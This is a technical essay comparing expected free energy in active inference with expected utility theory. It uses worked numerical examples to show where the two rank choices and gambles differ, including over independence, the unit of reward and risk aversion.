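# Does expected free energy in active inference amount to expected utility?

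## What are expected free energy and expected utility?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience, developed mainly by Karl Friston and his collaborators at University College London. It describes an agent that uses a single probabilistic model of its surroundings both to interpret them and to choose what to do. The model includes the agent's goals, as a probability distribution in which preferred outcomes have high probability, whereas other theories give the agent a reward to collect. The agent chooses the actions that minimize expected free energy, or G. Researchers have used active inference to model human choice and psychiatric disorders, and to control robots.

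Expected utility theory is older and much better established than active inference. It is the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy. Each outcome gets a number for how desirable it is, and the agent takes the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of these numbers. Proponents of active inference present this rule as a special case of their own. To judge that claim, we need to define expected free energy and expected utility exactly and specify what "amounts to" means.

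### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how far an agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

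The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, as well as their order. If the three utilities become 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each does not change how the options rank.

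As for where the numbers come from, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that they can come from preferences between gambles, provided those preferences obey certain axioms. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives five, picked for teaching and slightly different from the original list:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
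- Transitivity: an agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Continuity: if one gamble ranks strictly between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as it. People who say that no chance of £10 could justify a risk of death still cross the road to pick up a £10 note.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it likes "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is. The part that two gambles share makes no difference.
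- Reduction of compound lotteries: only the final probabilities count. A prize for three heads in a row is worth the same as that prize for drawing the one yellow ball among eight.

An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Stefánsson stresses the word "represented". The utilities describe the preferences numerically, and the agent need not recognize them or compute with them.

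### Surprise, entropy and divergence

Active inference takes its vocabulary from information theory. The surprise of an event is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p, measured in nats. An event with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61 nats. This technical term does not imply that the agent feels surprised.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes it as expected surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.33 nats.

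The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution Q lies from another, P:

KL[Q ‖ P] = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its value can depend on which distribution comes first. The divergence of a fair coin from the nine-in-ten coin is 0.51 nats, and the divergence in the other direction is 0.37 nats.

### The model and its free energy

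A generative model is a joint probability distribution over the observations an agent can receive and the hidden states of the world that produce them. The states are hidden because the agent can't access them directly and has to infer them, as Heins, Millidge and colleagues (2022) explain in *pymdp*, a paper on a software library for building active inference agents.

Suppose the hidden state is whether rain is coming, which has probability 0.6, and the observation is a barometer reading. The reading is low with probability 0.9 if rain is coming and 0.2 if it is not. A low reading then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so its surprise is 0.48 nats. By Bayes' rule, a low reading raises the probability of rain to 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87.

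In a large model this calculation is out of reach, because the sum over hidden states has too many terms. Variational inference replaces it with a search. The agent tries out a distribution Q(s) over the hidden states and scores it by its variational free energy:

F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)]

Since P(o, s) is the probability of the observation times the posterior P(s | o), the score splits into −ln P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]. The first part is the surprise of the observation, which does not depend on Q. The second part is never negative, so F is an upper bound on surprise, and lowering it brings Q closer to the correct posterior. An agent that sees the low reading but keeps its old belief of 0.6 has F = 0.71 nats. If it updates its belief to 0.87, F falls to 0.48, which equals the surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, derive the same bound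 from Jensen's inequality.

All of this concerns data that the agent already has. Nothing in it yet favours one future over another.

### Goals as probabilities

To turn such a model into an agent with goals, active inference adds a preference distribution, P̃, which gives high probability to the observations or states that the agent seeks. In an example from Heins and colleagues, the model assigns a high probability to a body temperature reading of 37 degrees, and the agent acts to bring that reading about. Millidge and colleagues describe this as reversing the usual question about action, since the agent assumes that it has reached its goals and infers which actions would most probably have led there.

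The score of a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, is its expected free energy:

G(plan) = E[ ln Q(s | plan) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

Here Q(s | plan) is the agent's prediction of the states the plan will bring about. The expectation is over those states and the observations they would produce, because the agent has not made the observations yet. Lower scores are better. The formula looks like the one for F, except for the expectation over future observations and the tilde on P̃, but Millidge and colleagues doubt that it follows from the formula for F.

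One choice remains, namely how to fill in P̃(o, s). Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, describes the most popular one: a preference over observations, P̃(o), times a distribution of states given observations. If the agent's own future posterior serves as the second factor, G becomes the expected value of −ln P̃(o) minus the information gain, which is the expected divergence of the agent's beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before it. (Other authors put the preferences on states and divide G into "risk" and "ambiguity", neither of which has its economic meaning.)

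Suppose an agent is indifferent between low and high barometer readings, so that each has a preference of 0.5, and it must choose between consulting the working barometer and a broken one that reads low half the time in any weather. The preference part of G is 0.69 nats for both. The expected information gain is 0.27 nats for the working barometer and zero for the broken one, so G is 0.42 nats for the working barometer and 0.69 for the broken one. The agent chooses the working barometer because its G is lower, even though the agent doesn't care what it reads and has no later decision to make.

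Scores become choices through an exponential:

Q(plan) ∝ exp(−G(plan))

A plan whose G is one nat lower than another's is e times as probable (about 2.7 times). In the barometer example, the probabilities are 57 and 43 per cent. In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021), the agent samples a plan from this distribution and carries out its next action. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020), the agent instead adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and takes the action with the largest total.

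### From reward to preference

Anyone who wants to compare the two theories has to put the same goals into both. The usual translation is an exponential as well:

P̃(o) ∝ exp(β R(o))

R is the reward or utility of an outcome, and β, the preference precision, sets how strongly the distribution favours better outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues interpret β as the agent's motivation to occupy the most rewarding states. Taking logarithms gives ln P̃(o) = β R(o) − c, where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one and is the same for every outcome. Log preference is therefore reward measured with a different unit and zero point, and it serves as utility in active inference.

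The walker's utilities can serve as a test case. At β = 1, they become preferences of 0.993 for dry with free hands, 0.0067 for dry with the umbrella and 0.00005 for wet. If we treat these three outcomes as states that the walker observes directly once they occur, G is just the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, which is how Da Costa and colleagues define it when no states are hidden.

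| Act | Expected utility | G at β = 1 | Weight | G at β = 0.5 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5.01 | 58% | 2.59 | 46% |
| Leave umbrella | 4 | 5.33 | 42% | 2.41 | 54% |

At β = 1, both rules favour taking the umbrella, although the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.33 under G. At β = 0.5, the rules give different answers. Leaving the umbrella makes the outcome uncertain, with an entropy of 0.67 nats, and G subtracts that entropy because the walker will learn which outcome occurred. The expected log preference favours taking the umbrella by only β nats, so minimising G favours leaving the umbrella whenever β is below 0.67.

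Halving every utility doesn't affect choices under expected utility theory, but in this example it reverses the choice under expected free energy. The unit of reward therefore matters in active inference, and a modeller who translates a reward function into preferences needs a way to set β. Adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't affect choices under either rule, because the constant is absorbed into c.

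### Plans and policies

In the definition above, G scores a plan. Much of the active inference literature calls this a "policy", but in reinforcement learning and control theory a policy is a rule that chooses each action from the current state or belief. Da Costa and colleagues devote a remark to this confusion. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) also distinguish the two terms, defining a plan as a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance and a policy as a state-dependent distribution over actions.

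*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* models driving behaviour, and an example from it shows why the distinction between a plan and a policy matters. A driver wants to overtake but does not know whether another car is coming up from behind in the next lane. "Check the mirror, then pull out" is a plan, while "check the mirror, and pull out if the lane is clear" is a policy. If the driver values only getting past safely, the glance is useful under the policy because it can prevent a collision, but it achieves nothing under the plan because the car pulls out whatever the mirror shows.

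Open-loop planning assumes that future observations will not change later actions, while closed-loop planning allows for such changes. As *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out, G in its standard form scores fixed action sequences and does not itself represent choices that depend on what the agent will see. Sophisticated inference, a recursive version of G, removes this limit by evaluating later actions under the beliefs the agent would hold by then. If G is computed with one kind of planning and expected utility with the other, comparing them can easily become a comparison between fixed plans and policies that respond to observations.

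### Where the dispute comes from

In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) presented G as a theory of choice. They divided negative G into extrinsic value, which they equated with expected utility defined by prior preferences, and epistemic value, which is information gain. On their account, this resolves the problem of when to explore and when to exploit, because the agent seeks information until there is none left to gain and then chooses by expected utility alone.

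The meaning of the extra part was in doubt from the start. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, published in the same issue of the journal, Ortega and Braun (2015) accepted that it can act as an exploration bonus under certain conditions. They also offered another interpretation, in which the information terms are the costs of processing information for an agent with limited capacity.

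Sajid and colleagues explicitly presented G as the general case. It reduces to expected utility without the information gain, and to optimal Bayesian design, the statistical theory of choosing the most informative experiment, without the preferences. In their simulations of a simple maze, the utility maximizer went for the reward without first consulting an informative cue. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still describes G as the basis of optimal behaviour in the sense of both decision theory and experimental design. *Regimes of Expectations*, which models social conformity, makes the stronger criticism that theories built on utility miss the intrinsic value of resolving uncertainty.

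Wei replies that utility maximizers already take information into account. In problems with hidden states, the policy that maximizes expected reward balances exploring against exploiting, as researchers in reinforcement learning have long known. For example, a driver who cares only about overtaking safely will check the mirror if the decision to pull out can wait for what it shows. Sajid and colleagues define a policy as an action trajectory, and a utility maximizer that scores trajectories cannot account for its own later use of a cue. Their simulation therefore does not show how a closed-loop utility maximizer would behave in the maze.

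The two accounts still differ on the broken barometer. When nothing is at stake and nothing is left to decide, an agent that minimizes G still has a reason to prefer the working instrument, but an expected utility maximizer has none, however far ahead it plans, unless knowing about the weather has utility for it.

### Three readings of the question

Taken literally, the claim that expected free energy amounts to expected utility means that negative G and expected utility are the same function, up to the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale. The natural candidate for the utility is log preference. *Active Inference with People* (2026), on the design of adaptive experiments, writes G as two terms and interprets only one of them as an expected utility, with ln P̃ as the reward. For the claim to hold, the other term, information gain, would have to be zero or the same for every plan.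 The umbrella example is a counterexample, because at β = 0.5 the two scores rank the acts in opposite orders, and changing the zero or the positive unit of the scale cannot change a ranking.

A weaker claim is that expected free energy and expected utility lead to the same choice. Two different functions can have the same best option, as they do for the walker at any β above 0.67. Da Costa and colleagues prove such results for the limit in which β goes to infinity and the preference distribution keeps only the most rewarding outcomes. These results hold only under their conditions, so one has to ask how large β is, how many steps ahead the agent plans, and whether it is choosing a plan or a policy. The same questions apply to the utility maximizer it is compared with.

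The claim can also be about representation, meaning that an observer who sees only the agent's choices could find some utility function whose expectation those choices maximize. This function might be quite unlike ln P̃. It exists if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, one of which is independence. Because ln Q(s | plan) is inside the expectation, an outcome's contribution to G depends on how probable the plan makes it, which conflicts with independence for gambles over ordinary outcomes.

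The answer then depends largely on what counts as an outcome. Wei rewrites G as a reward that depends on the agent's beliefs and includes information gain. If utility can attach to beliefs as well as to getting wet or staying dry, the observer has many more candidate functions from which to find one that fits. But we learn less about an agent from the existence of such a function as the definition of an outcome becomes broader.

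## How does expected free energy divide into risk and ambiguity?

Whether negative G matches an expected utility depends on what it contains besides the expected log preference. The literature divides G in two main ways, both starting from the same definition:

G(plan) = E[ ln Q(s | plan) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

The agent's joint prediction is Q(o, s | plan) = P(o | s) Q(s | plan). To divide expected free energy into risk and ambiguity, we also have to factor the joint preference P̃(o, s).

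### Log preference and information gain

With preferences on observations and the agent's own posterior as the second factor, P̃(o, s) is P̃(o) Q(s | o, plan), and the definition becomes

G = E[ ln Q(s | plan) − ln Q(s | o, plan) − ln P̃(o) ]

G = −E[ ln P̃(o) ] − E[ ln Q(s | o, plan) − ln Q(s | plan) ]

The second expectation is the information gain, so G is the negative expected log preference minus the information gain. Proponents also call the expected log preference pragmatic value and the information gain intrinsic value. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes the same sum in the opposite order, as information gain with costs or constraints added.

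The second factor, Q(s | o, plan), varies with the plan, so only P̃(o) stays fixed from one plan to the next. A P̃(o, s) built this way therefore contains the agent's predictions as well as its goals.

### From information gain to ambiguity

Bayes' rule links the two beliefs in the information gain to the likelihood:

Q(s | o, plan) / Q(s | plan) = P(o | s) / Q(o | plan)

Taking logarithms and averaging turns the information gain into a difference of two entropies:

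information gain = H[ Q(o | plan) ] − E[ H[ P(o | s) ] ]

The first entropy measures how unsure the agent is about what it will observe. The second is the ambiguity, the uncertainty about the observation that would remain on average if the agent knew the state. The agent can learn from an observation only if it can't already predict it, and it learns nothing about the state from the part of the uncertainty that is due to noise.

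Putting this back into the first decomposition gives the second:

G = −E[ ln P̃(o) ] − H[ Q(o | plan) ] + ambiguity

G = KL[ Q(o | plan) ‖ P̃(o) ] + ambiguity

The divergence is the risk. The two expressions are equal for every plan and any outcome preferences, provided that the agent's posterior is the exact Bayesian one. The barometers from the earlier example, with equal preferences for low and high readings, confirm it (all values in nats):

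| | Working barometer | Broken barometer |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of predicted readings | 0.664 | 0.693 |
| Ambiguity | 0.395 | 0.693 |
| Information gain | 0.269 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.029 | 0 |
| G | 0.424 | 0.693 |

The working barometer carries slightly more risk because it reads low 62 per cent of the time, while the agent has no preference between readings. Its much lower ambiguity outweighs the extra risk.

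*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) connects minimizing risk with risk aversion in prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people choose between gambles. The connection is weaker than the shared word suggests, because risk in expected free energy contains the entropy of predicted outcomes with a minus sign. If two plans have the same expected log preference, the one with more spread-out outcomes has the lower risk, whereas a person who is risk averse in the economist's sense would pay to reduce the spread.

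### Unknown parameters and novelty

So far the agent has known the likelihood P(o | s). It may instead be unsure how reliable the barometer is, in which case the model needs parameters, A, with a distribution of their own. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, extend the definition accordingly:

G(plan) = E[ ln Q(s | plan) Q(A) − ln P̃(o, s, A) ]

Factoring the preferences as P̃(o) Q(s | o, plan) Q(A | o, s) now produces two information gains:

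G = −E[ ln P̃(o) ] − salience − novelty

Salience is the expected information gain about hidden states, and novelty is the expected gain about the model's parameters, given those states. For example, to learn how accurate its barometer is, an agent has to read it when it already knows the weather.

The other decomposition depends on how the agent computes ambiguity. If it averages the likelihood over its uncertainty about A and then takes the entropy, G is risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. If it takes the entropy for each possible A and then averages, the ambiguity term already accounts for novelty, so G is risk plus ambiguity. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The averaged likelihood has an entropy of 0.69 nats and the novelty of a toss is also 0.69 nats, so the difference is zero. The entropy conditional on the parameters is already zero. *Sophisticated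 Policies from Epistemic Priors* prints the conditional version and also subtracts novelty, which would score the coin at −0.69 by counting novelty twice.

### Preferences over outcomes and preferences over states

The other way to fill in P̃(o, s) is to put the preferences on hidden states and leave the likelihood as it is, so that P̃(o, s) = P(o | s) P̃(s). The derivation is shorter:

G = E[ ln Q(s | plan) − ln P̃(s) ] − E[ ln P(o | s) ]

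G = KL[ Q(s | plan) ‖ P̃(s) ] + ambiguity

The ambiguity is the same as before, but the risk now compares predicted with preferred states. To see how the two risks are related, let the outcome preferences be the ones that the state preferences imply, P̃(o) = Σ P(o | s) P̃(s). Predictions and preferences then share a likelihood, which cancels when one is divided by the other, so the divergence between the two joint distributions equals the risk over states. Splitting the same joint divergence by observation gives

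KL[ Q(s | plan) ‖ P̃(s) ] = KL[ Q(o | plan) ‖ P̃(o) ] + E[ KL[ Q(s | o, plan) ‖ P̃(s | o) ] ]

The last term can't be negative because it is an average of divergences, so risk over states is at least as large as risk over outcomes. Friston and colleagues call this term the expected evidence bound, as does *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), a review of the theory's mathematics. Both replace risk over states with risk over outcomes on the assumption that this term is small.

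It can be large enough to change the decision. Suppose a traveller could get clean water, contaminated water or no water, and prefers these states with probabilities 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Both kinds of water look alike, so the traveller observes only a full cup or an empty one, and the implied outcome preferences are 0.91 and 0.09. The traveller knows that the only well nearby is contaminated. Each state produces just one observation, so the ambiguity is zero and G equals the risk.

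| Plan | Risk over states | Risk over outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the cup at the well | 4.61 | 0.09 |
| Go without | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The traveller does not drink from the well under state preferences, but does under the implied outcome preferences. The expected evidence bound for the well is 4.51 nats because the traveller still knows that the water is contaminated after seeing a full cup, whereas the preference distribution, given a full cup, assigns a probability of 98.9 per cent to clean water.

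Millidge and colleagues present both factorizations and call them mathematically equivalent, though they add that behaviour might differ. Their proof swaps P(o | s) P̃(s) for P̃(o) Q(s | o, plan), as if the two were the same joint distribution. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show how much this demands. If the preference distribution has the same likelihood as the agent's model and also the same posterior, then its distribution over states must equal the agent's prior over states. The agent would have to expect exactly what it wants. (The proof divides by P(o | s), so there is an exception when observations identify the state, because the posteriors then agree whatever the preferences are.)

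### Do the published formulas share one definition?

Champion and colleagues also tackle the more general question of whether the formulas that go by the name of expected free energy follow from a single root. They consider four:

- risk over states plus ambiguity
- risk over outcomes plus ambiguity
- negative expected log preference minus information gain
- the negative entropy of predicted states minus the expected value of ln P̃(o, s)

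The fourth is the definition at the start of this section, read term by term. Its entropy term favours plans that keep many states reachable.

Earlier derivations often applied Bayes' rule to factors taken from different distributions, where it does not hold. To avoid this error, Champion and colleagues separate a forecast distribution, which contains the agent's predictions, from a target distribution, which contains its preferences. They also require the target to have the same likelihood as the agent's model.

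Champion and colleagues first take risk over outcomes plus ambiguity as the root, the definition from which the other three formulas should follow. The formula with information gain equals the root, by the steps above. Risk over states plus ambiguity is an upper bound on the root, and the entropy formula equals that bound. They count all four formulas as recovered, on the grounds that minimizing the bound also minimizes the root. The traveller is a counterexample, since not drinking minimizes the bound but drinking minimizes the root. The state-risk and entropy formulas are therefore recovered only in a weak sense. They also found no rigorous derivation of this root from anything more basic.

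Champion and colleagues' other root is risk over states plus ambiguity. This one does have a derivation, in the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states at some future time. But only the entropy formula follows from this root. The remaining two formulas are lower bounds on the root, and Champion and colleagues accept that minimizing a lower bound does not minimize the quantity it bounds.

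The shared likelihood also rules out some preferences. In their example, with two states and two observations, the first observation has probability 0.6 in one state and 0.4 in the other, and the agent wants it with probability 0.8. No mixture of the two states can produce it more than 60 per cent of the time. Solving the equations anyway gives the preferred states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. The permitted outcome preferences are the weighted averages of what the individual states produce, so the preferred probability of the first observation must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The modeller can choose outcome preferences freely only if every state has its own unmistakable observation.

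This restriction causes a problem for anyone who translates rewards into preferences. If the first observation has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, P̃ ∝ exp(βR) stays within the permitted range only if β is at most ln 1.5, or about 0.41. No preferences over states correspond to a stronger preference for the reward.

An agent with preferences only over outcomes can ignore all this, and Champion and colleagues stress that working implementations exist with either outcome preferences or state preferences. Problems arise when a model needs both kinds at once, or when someone applies a result from one formula to another. State preferences are always valid, but they can be hard to specify. For instance, when a neural network learns its own hidden states, nobody may know which of them to prefer.

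The four formulas for G can coincide. Champion and colleagues report that Friston and colleagues consider systems with vanishingly small random fluctuations, where hardly any information is lost between a state and its observation. In these systems, ambiguity disappears and the two kinds of risk become equal. G then consists only of risk, which is still a divergence.

### Expected utility by deletion

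Sajid and colleagues derive their two special cases by removing parts of G. To remove preferences, they set the expected log preference to zero. (Equal preferences over n outcomes give −ln n, but that is the same for every plan.) The agent then maximizes information gain, as in optimal Bayesian design. This is a special case in the ordinary sense, because the modeller gets it by choosing a flat P̃, without changing the formula for G. The choice between the two barometers was an example.

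They obtain expected utility "in the absence of ambiguity and relative risk". It helps to write G in three parts:

G = −E[ ln P̃(o) ] − H[ Q(o | plan) ] + ambiguity

Only the first part of the risk is an expected utility with its sign reversed. Isolating it requires deleting both the entropy and the ambiguity, which together are the information gain. Sajid and colleagues delete both in their equation for outcome preferences. "Relative risk" must therefore mean the entropy part of the risk, since deleting all of the risk would delete the preferences too. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* supports this reading, as it describes ambiguity and relative risk together as intrinsic value.

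Deleting the ambiguity alone leaves

G − ambiguity = KL[ Q(o | plan) ‖ P̃(o) ]

This is the objective of KL control, an engineering method that steers a system's predicted behaviour towards a target distribution. It also contains ln Q(o | plan), so it is not an expected utility with ln P̃ as the utility. In the umbrella example, which has no ambiguity, the ln Q(o | plan) term alone reversed the choice at β = 0.5. Friston and colleagues define a family of objectives in which an adjustable factor multiplies the ambiguity. A factor of zero gives KL control and a factor of one gives G, but no value removes the entropy of Q(o | plan).

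For preferences over states, Sajid and colleagues delete a different quantity, the ambiguity minus the entropy of the predicted states, which leaves −E[ ln P̃(s) ]. They expect this version and the one for outcomes to produce comparable behaviour, but the two lead the traveller to different choices. The expected log preference over states is higher for going without (−2.41) than for the well (−4.61), while the expected log preference over outcomes is higher for the well (−0.09) than for going without (−2.41).

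G becomes a criterion for experimental design when the preference distribution P̃ is flat. However, no choice of P̃ makes G equal to expected utility in general, because P̃ does not appear in the information gain. Raising β only makes the information gain small relative to the preferences, which is the limit that Da Costa and colleagues study.

The gain is zero if the outcome of every plan is certain, but then expected utility has no uncertainty to average over. It is also zero if the states are certain and only the observations are random. Suppose the modeller describes leaving the umbrella as leading to one known state, in which the walker observes getting wet with probability 0.6. Entropy and ambiguity then cancel, and at β = 0.5 the G of leaving the umbrella rises from 2.41 to 3.09. The G of taking it is still 2.59, which is now lower, so the walker takes it. The probabilities and preferences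 have not changed, so the expected utility of each plan is the same under both descriptions.

The deletion proves that negative G has an expected log preference as one of its summands. If the other summand is the same for every plan, negative G and expected utility rank plans identically. Otherwise the deletion doesn't establish whether they agree, because any rule that adds a term to expected utility reduces to expected utility when that term is deleted, even if the term is a bonus for every left turn in a plan.

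Sajid and colleagues conclude, more strongly, that maximizing expected utility is optimal only when the deleted terms really are absent. This assumes that G is the standard of optimality, which a defender of expected utility disputes. They summarize active inference as Bayesian decision theory plus optimal Bayesian design. That describes the formula accurately, but the formula also fixes the relative weight of the two parts. With P̃ ∝ exp(βR), one nat of information is worth 1/β units of reward, whether or not the agent can ever use what it learns.

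## Does it rank gambles the way an expected utility does?

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If a fair coin decides between two plans, the expected utility of the toss lies exactly halfway between the expected utilities of the plans. G does not work this way. When the agent observes the outcomes directly, and p(o) is the probability that a plan gives to each of them,

G = Σ p(o) ln p(o) − Σ p(o) ln P̃(o)

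The second sum is linear, and on its own it would rank gambles as an expected utility does. The first sum is the negative of the entropy, which makes G convex. A coin toss between two plans that predict different outcomes therefore always has a lower G than the average of the two. If the plans have no outcomes in common, the G of a fair coin toss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, below that average.

Suppose only two outcomes are possible and the agent prefers them equally, so each has a preferred probability of 0.5. Getting either outcome for certain has an expected free energy (G) of 0.693. A fair coin toss between them has a G of 0, because the predicted distribution equals the preferred one. Since the agent minimizes G, it strictly prefers the toss to either certain outcome, whereas an expected utility maximizer is indifferent among all three.

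This preference breaks the independence axiom, by which replacing one part of a gamble with something at least as good can't make the gamble worse. Take the coin toss between A and B. The agent likes A at least as much as B, so putting A in B's place should do no harm. But the replacement turns the toss into A for certain, and G rises from 0 to 0.693. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's representation requires independence, so no utility function over A and B has an expectation that ranks these gambles as negative G does. (A utility that also depends on the agent's beliefs is another matter.)

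Even when one plan is better than the other, the agent prefers a fair coin flip between them to the better plan if the plans have no outcomes in common and their G values differ by less than 2 ln 2, or about 1.386 nats.

### One gamble, two models

The following example does not come from the literature. Its figures are original arithmetic from the definition of G.

An agent has a preference of 0.8 for outcome A and 0.2 for outcome B. It can have A for certain, or a gamble that gives A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. If utility is the log of preference, A for certain has the higher expected utility, because the gamble gives the worse outcome B a fifth of the time.

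Getting A for certain has a G of −ln 0.8, or 0.223. The gamble's G depends on where the randomness enters the model. In one model, chance selects one of two hidden states, and the agent then observes which state it is in. In the other, the gamble leads to a single known state, and the observation is random.

| | A for certain | Gamble, chance selects the state | Gamble, chance is observation noise |
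|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| G | 0.223 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Expected log preference | −0.223 | −0.500 | −0.500 |

The gamble has no risk in either model, because it produces A and B in the preferred proportions. In the first model it has no ambiguity either, so the agent prefers it to getting A for certain. This second violation of independence is sharper than the first, because the agent strictly prefers A to B and still gains by accepting B a fifth of the time. In the noise model, entropy and ambiguity cancel, as in the second description of the umbrella example, and the agent chooses A.

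The two models can also be mixed. In one such mixture, two hidden states each produce the wrong outcome with some small probability, and the chance of each state is adjusted so that A still comes up 80 per cent of the time. The ambiguity grows with the probability of error. Once that probability passes about 6 per cent, the ambiguity exceeds 0.223 and the agent switches from the gamble to A.

Someone defending G could answer that the two models describe different worlds, which is true if the state lasts long enough to be observed twice. Under the first model, the second observation will match the first, while under the noise model the two will sometimes differ, so data could decide between them. But if the outcome is final and the agent sees it only once, both models give the same probability to everything the agent will ever observe. No evidence could then favour either model, yet the choice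 between A and the gamble still depends on which one the modeller wrote down.

### The unit of reward

In the umbrella example, halving the utilities reversed the choice under G. A simpler case shows how the point of reversal depends on β. Let there be two fully observed outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0, and let the agent choose between the reward for certain and a fair chance of it. With P̃ ∝ exp(βR), the difference in G between the two is

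G(gamble) − G(certain) = β/2 − ln 2

The gamble wins when β is below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

| β | Preference for the reward | G, reward for certain | G, fair gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.474 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| 1.386 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.434 |

Suppose a modeller leaves β at 1 and the reward is a two-pound coin. If the modeller counts in pounds, the reward is 2 and the agent prefers getting the coin for certain to tossing for it. If the modeller counts in coins instead, the reward is 1 and the agent prefers the toss.

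Raising β reduces the problem without removing it. The gamble with the lowest G gives the reward with exactly its preferred probability, which is less than one at any finite β, so some uncertain gamble always has a lower G than a certain reward. For instance, a 99 per cent chance of the reward has a lower G than a certain reward as long as β is below 5.6. As β grows, the set of gambles that beat the certain reward shrinks, and in the limit it is empty.

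### Does minimizing risk make an agent risk averse?

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* links minimizing risk to the risk aversion of prospect theory, as do Da Costa and colleagues, but the entropy term in risk favours spread-out outcomes. We can see how strongly by giving an agent a choice between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2, where all outcomes are fully observed and P̃ ∝ exp(βR).

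The two options have the same expected log preference, so the gamble's risk is lower by its entropy, 0.693 nats, for any β. The agent is risk-seeking, since it would give up some reward to gamble. It prefers the toss to any certain reward below 1 + (ln 2)/β, which is 1.69 at β = 1.

An agent that minimizes risk can still avoid spread if its log preference falls steeply on both sides of a target. For example, its preferred distribution for body temperature might be normal, with a mean of 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan that produces normally distributed temperatures with the same mean has a risk of 0.81 nats if their standard deviation is 1 degree, zero if it is 0.5, and 1.13 nats if it is 0.1. The agent therefore ranks the steadiest of these three plans last, whereas an expected utility maximizer with the same log preferences would choose it.

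The caution in this example comes from the shape of ln P̃, which the expected utility maximizer shares. The entropy term works against that caution, and this is true in general. A certain outcome yields no information gain, so its G is its negative log preference. A gamble's G is its average negative log preference minus its information gain. If the certain outcome has the lower G despite this subtraction, it would also have the lower value without it. So whenever an agent minimizing G turns down a gamble for a certain outcome, an expected utility maximizer with the same log preferences does too. The reverse does not hold, as the main example shows. By the standard economists use to compare risk aversion, minimizing G therefore makes an agent less risk averse.

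### Conditioning on success

Perhaps the trouble comes from writing goals as probabilities at all. We can check this by looking at control as inference, an approach from reinforcement learning and control engineering that also treats choosing an action as inference. In its usual form, the modeller adds a binary variable for success, which is more probable when reward is higher, and the agent infers which actions it most probably took, assuming it succeeded.

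Suppose that, in the main example, success has probability 0.8 after outcome A and 0.2 after outcome B. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, read the preference distribution as a success probability in this way. The certain option, A, then succeeds with probability 0.8, and the gamble succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent that starts out equally likely to choose either option and conditions on success chooses the certain option with probability 54 per cent. The calculation uses only the gamble's overall probabilities of A and B, so the two models of the gamble give the same answer.

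The probability of success is linear in the outcome probabilities, so ranking gambles by it obeys independence. It is an expected utility, with P̃ rather than ln P̃ as the utility. Because P̃ is exponential in reward, this agent is risk-seeking. At β = 1, a 50–50 gamble between rewards of 0 and 2 is 1.54 times as likely to succeed as a certain reward of 1.

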